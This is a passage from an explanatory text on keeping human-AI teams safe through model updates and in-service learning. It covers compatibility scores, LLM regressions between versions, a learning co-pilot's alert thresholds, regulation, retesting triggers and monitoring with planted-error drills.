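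Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Teams did better if the update introduced no new errors, for example if Marvin's remaining errors were all on small blue squares. They did worse than teams with no update if it introduced new errors, because workers had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again. These workers lost money by relying on knowledge that had been correct before the update, although accepting everything after it would have earned them an average of 1 cent per object.

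The game showed workers the result after every object, but a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a patient has returned to hospital, and so would probably take longer to adjust. But a doctor might recognise some new errors from medical knowledge alone, whereas no worker could become an expert at the game.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

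compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Performance improved every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Even a higher score isn't always enough. In the invented example, the new version is still right in 860 of the 900 cases the old one got right, which gives a score of 0.96, but the team got worse because the 40 new errors fell where the person had stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for a particular user, which requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it.

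Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a strong one can make the machine less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the update to each user. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy on average, though the gain varied widely. Different users would then have different versions, and someone would have to verify each one.

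Language models show the same pattern of lost abilities. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates to openly available models. In one example, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal and the new one chose the howler monkey. The study found no single signal that predicted the new errors in every kind of task. Low confidence in the old model did not fully explain them, and explained less as tasks became harder, so rechecking only the low-confidence questions could miss some. For now, testers need to run both versions on a broad set of stored cases.

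Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for the user's inability to see how or why an update has changed a machine's behaviour. Performance eventually recovers as users adjust, but the period before then may be dangerous. Hatherley adds that copies of one machine can diverge if each hospital updates its own with local data. A doctor who works at two of these hospitals might then get different diagnoses for identical patients. Possible remedies include explanations that compare the two versions, ongoing reports on changes, and compatible updates, but Hatherley finds risks or limitations in each. Not updating the machine also carries a risk, because its accuracy can decline as patients, equipment or record-keeping change.

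### A co-pilot that learns its pilot's preferences

A machine can also change without anyone installing an update. For example, the learning version of the co-pilot adjusted its alert threshold to the pilot's responses. Neogi and colleagues report that its developers tried several learning methods, in which a positive response from the pilot raised the agent's preference for an action and a negative response lowered it.

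The developers had no firm rule for when the agent had learned enough, so they ran 50 trials and watched the preferences. With the scripted pilot, the preference for giving an alert settled at around 1.70 after about 35 trials, and the preference for staying silent at around −1.60. The outcome depended on the starting values, and a different stopping rule could have produced a different threshold. Neogi and colleagues call the decision to stop training "more an art than a science". The agent gave fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for each type of error and each phase of flight, but a verifier then has more thresholds to check.

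Davis reports that the project then proved each requirement again for the learning agent. This was necessary, but it does not show that the agent learned a good threshold. The sensor property proved earlier concerns what happens once the agent rates a sensor unreliable, so it could also hold for an agent that waits until the error is dangerously large.

One solution is to limit what the agent may learn. If engineers prove the team's properties for every threshold between, say, 5 and 15 metres, and separately show that any threshold in that range is safe, the agent can adapt within the range without a new proof. Pilots who share an aircraft would still need to know whose preferences the agent is using.

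Regulations do not yet fully address machines that keep learning in service. EASA's 2024 paper covers only models frozen at approval and excludes reinforcement learning. Freezing the co-pilot's preferences after training would therefore not be enough to bring it within the paper's scope, because it would still use reinforcement learning.

### What should trigger new tests

A change to either partner, or to the conditions they work in, can affect only some of the six claims. A verifier can save effort by deciding in advance which evidence each kind of change invalidates.

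| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New model, training data or standing instructions | Run both versions on the same stored cases, then test people on the cases where the new version makes different errors |
| New display, alert threshold or wording | Tests of understanding, and of how often people accept right and wrong information |
| New authority, such as permission to act when the pilot does not answer | Hazard analysis, contracts and proofs, then tests of handovers |
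| New conditions, such as searching at night | Truth, calibration and timing of reports in those conditions |
| New kinds of operator, or shorter training | Tests of understanding and of the ability to step in |
| A learned setting reaches its limit | Check why it moved, and repeat the proofs before widening the limit |

Hatherley cites research showing that even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. The comparison on stored cases is therefore still needed when a developer describes an update as minor.

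That comparison greatly reduces the amount of testing needed with people. In the invented example, it would reveal the 40 new errors, and testers could put ten similar ones into a simulator. An operator who still caught 80 per cent of errors would have only a 3 per cent chance of catching five or fewer of the ten, compared with 98 per cent for an operator who caught 25 per cent. Ten cases would probably expose one operator's problem, but testers would need several operators to find out how common it was.

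### Watching the team in service

Finding the same problem after release takes longer. A monitor would need about 600 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the team's error rate from 2 to 3.6 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. By then, the team would have let through about 22 errors instead of 12. The calculation assumes that somebody eventually discovers every error. On the moor, nobody normally returns to an area that the aircraft has reported as empty, so the rescue service would have to search a random sample of those areas again.

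Other measures can give earlier warning. EASA's questions for regulators cover declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. For a team, engineers should also track how often the operator vetoes the machine, how long answers take, how often the machine departs from what it announced, and how long it operates outside its design domain. A sudden fall in vetoes could mean the machine has improved or the operator has stopped checking. Occasional drills with planted errors would help engineers tell which.

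The organisation needs to agree beforehand how it will respond to what monitoring finds. For example, if operators miss more than a set share of planted errors, it might return to the old version or withdraw the machine's permission to act alone. But returning to the old version would require operators who have adapted to the new one to readjust.

Neogi and colleagues accept that some hazards will appear only in service, perhaps after a long time. They recommend introducing new kinds of teaming in stages, beginning with work such as fighting wildfires or hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk could also benefit substantially. Operators would collect data at each stage to spot trouble before it caused even a near miss. For the search aircraft, an early stage might be a second pass over ground that a rescue party has already covered, so that finding a missing walker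 does not depend on the aircraft alone.
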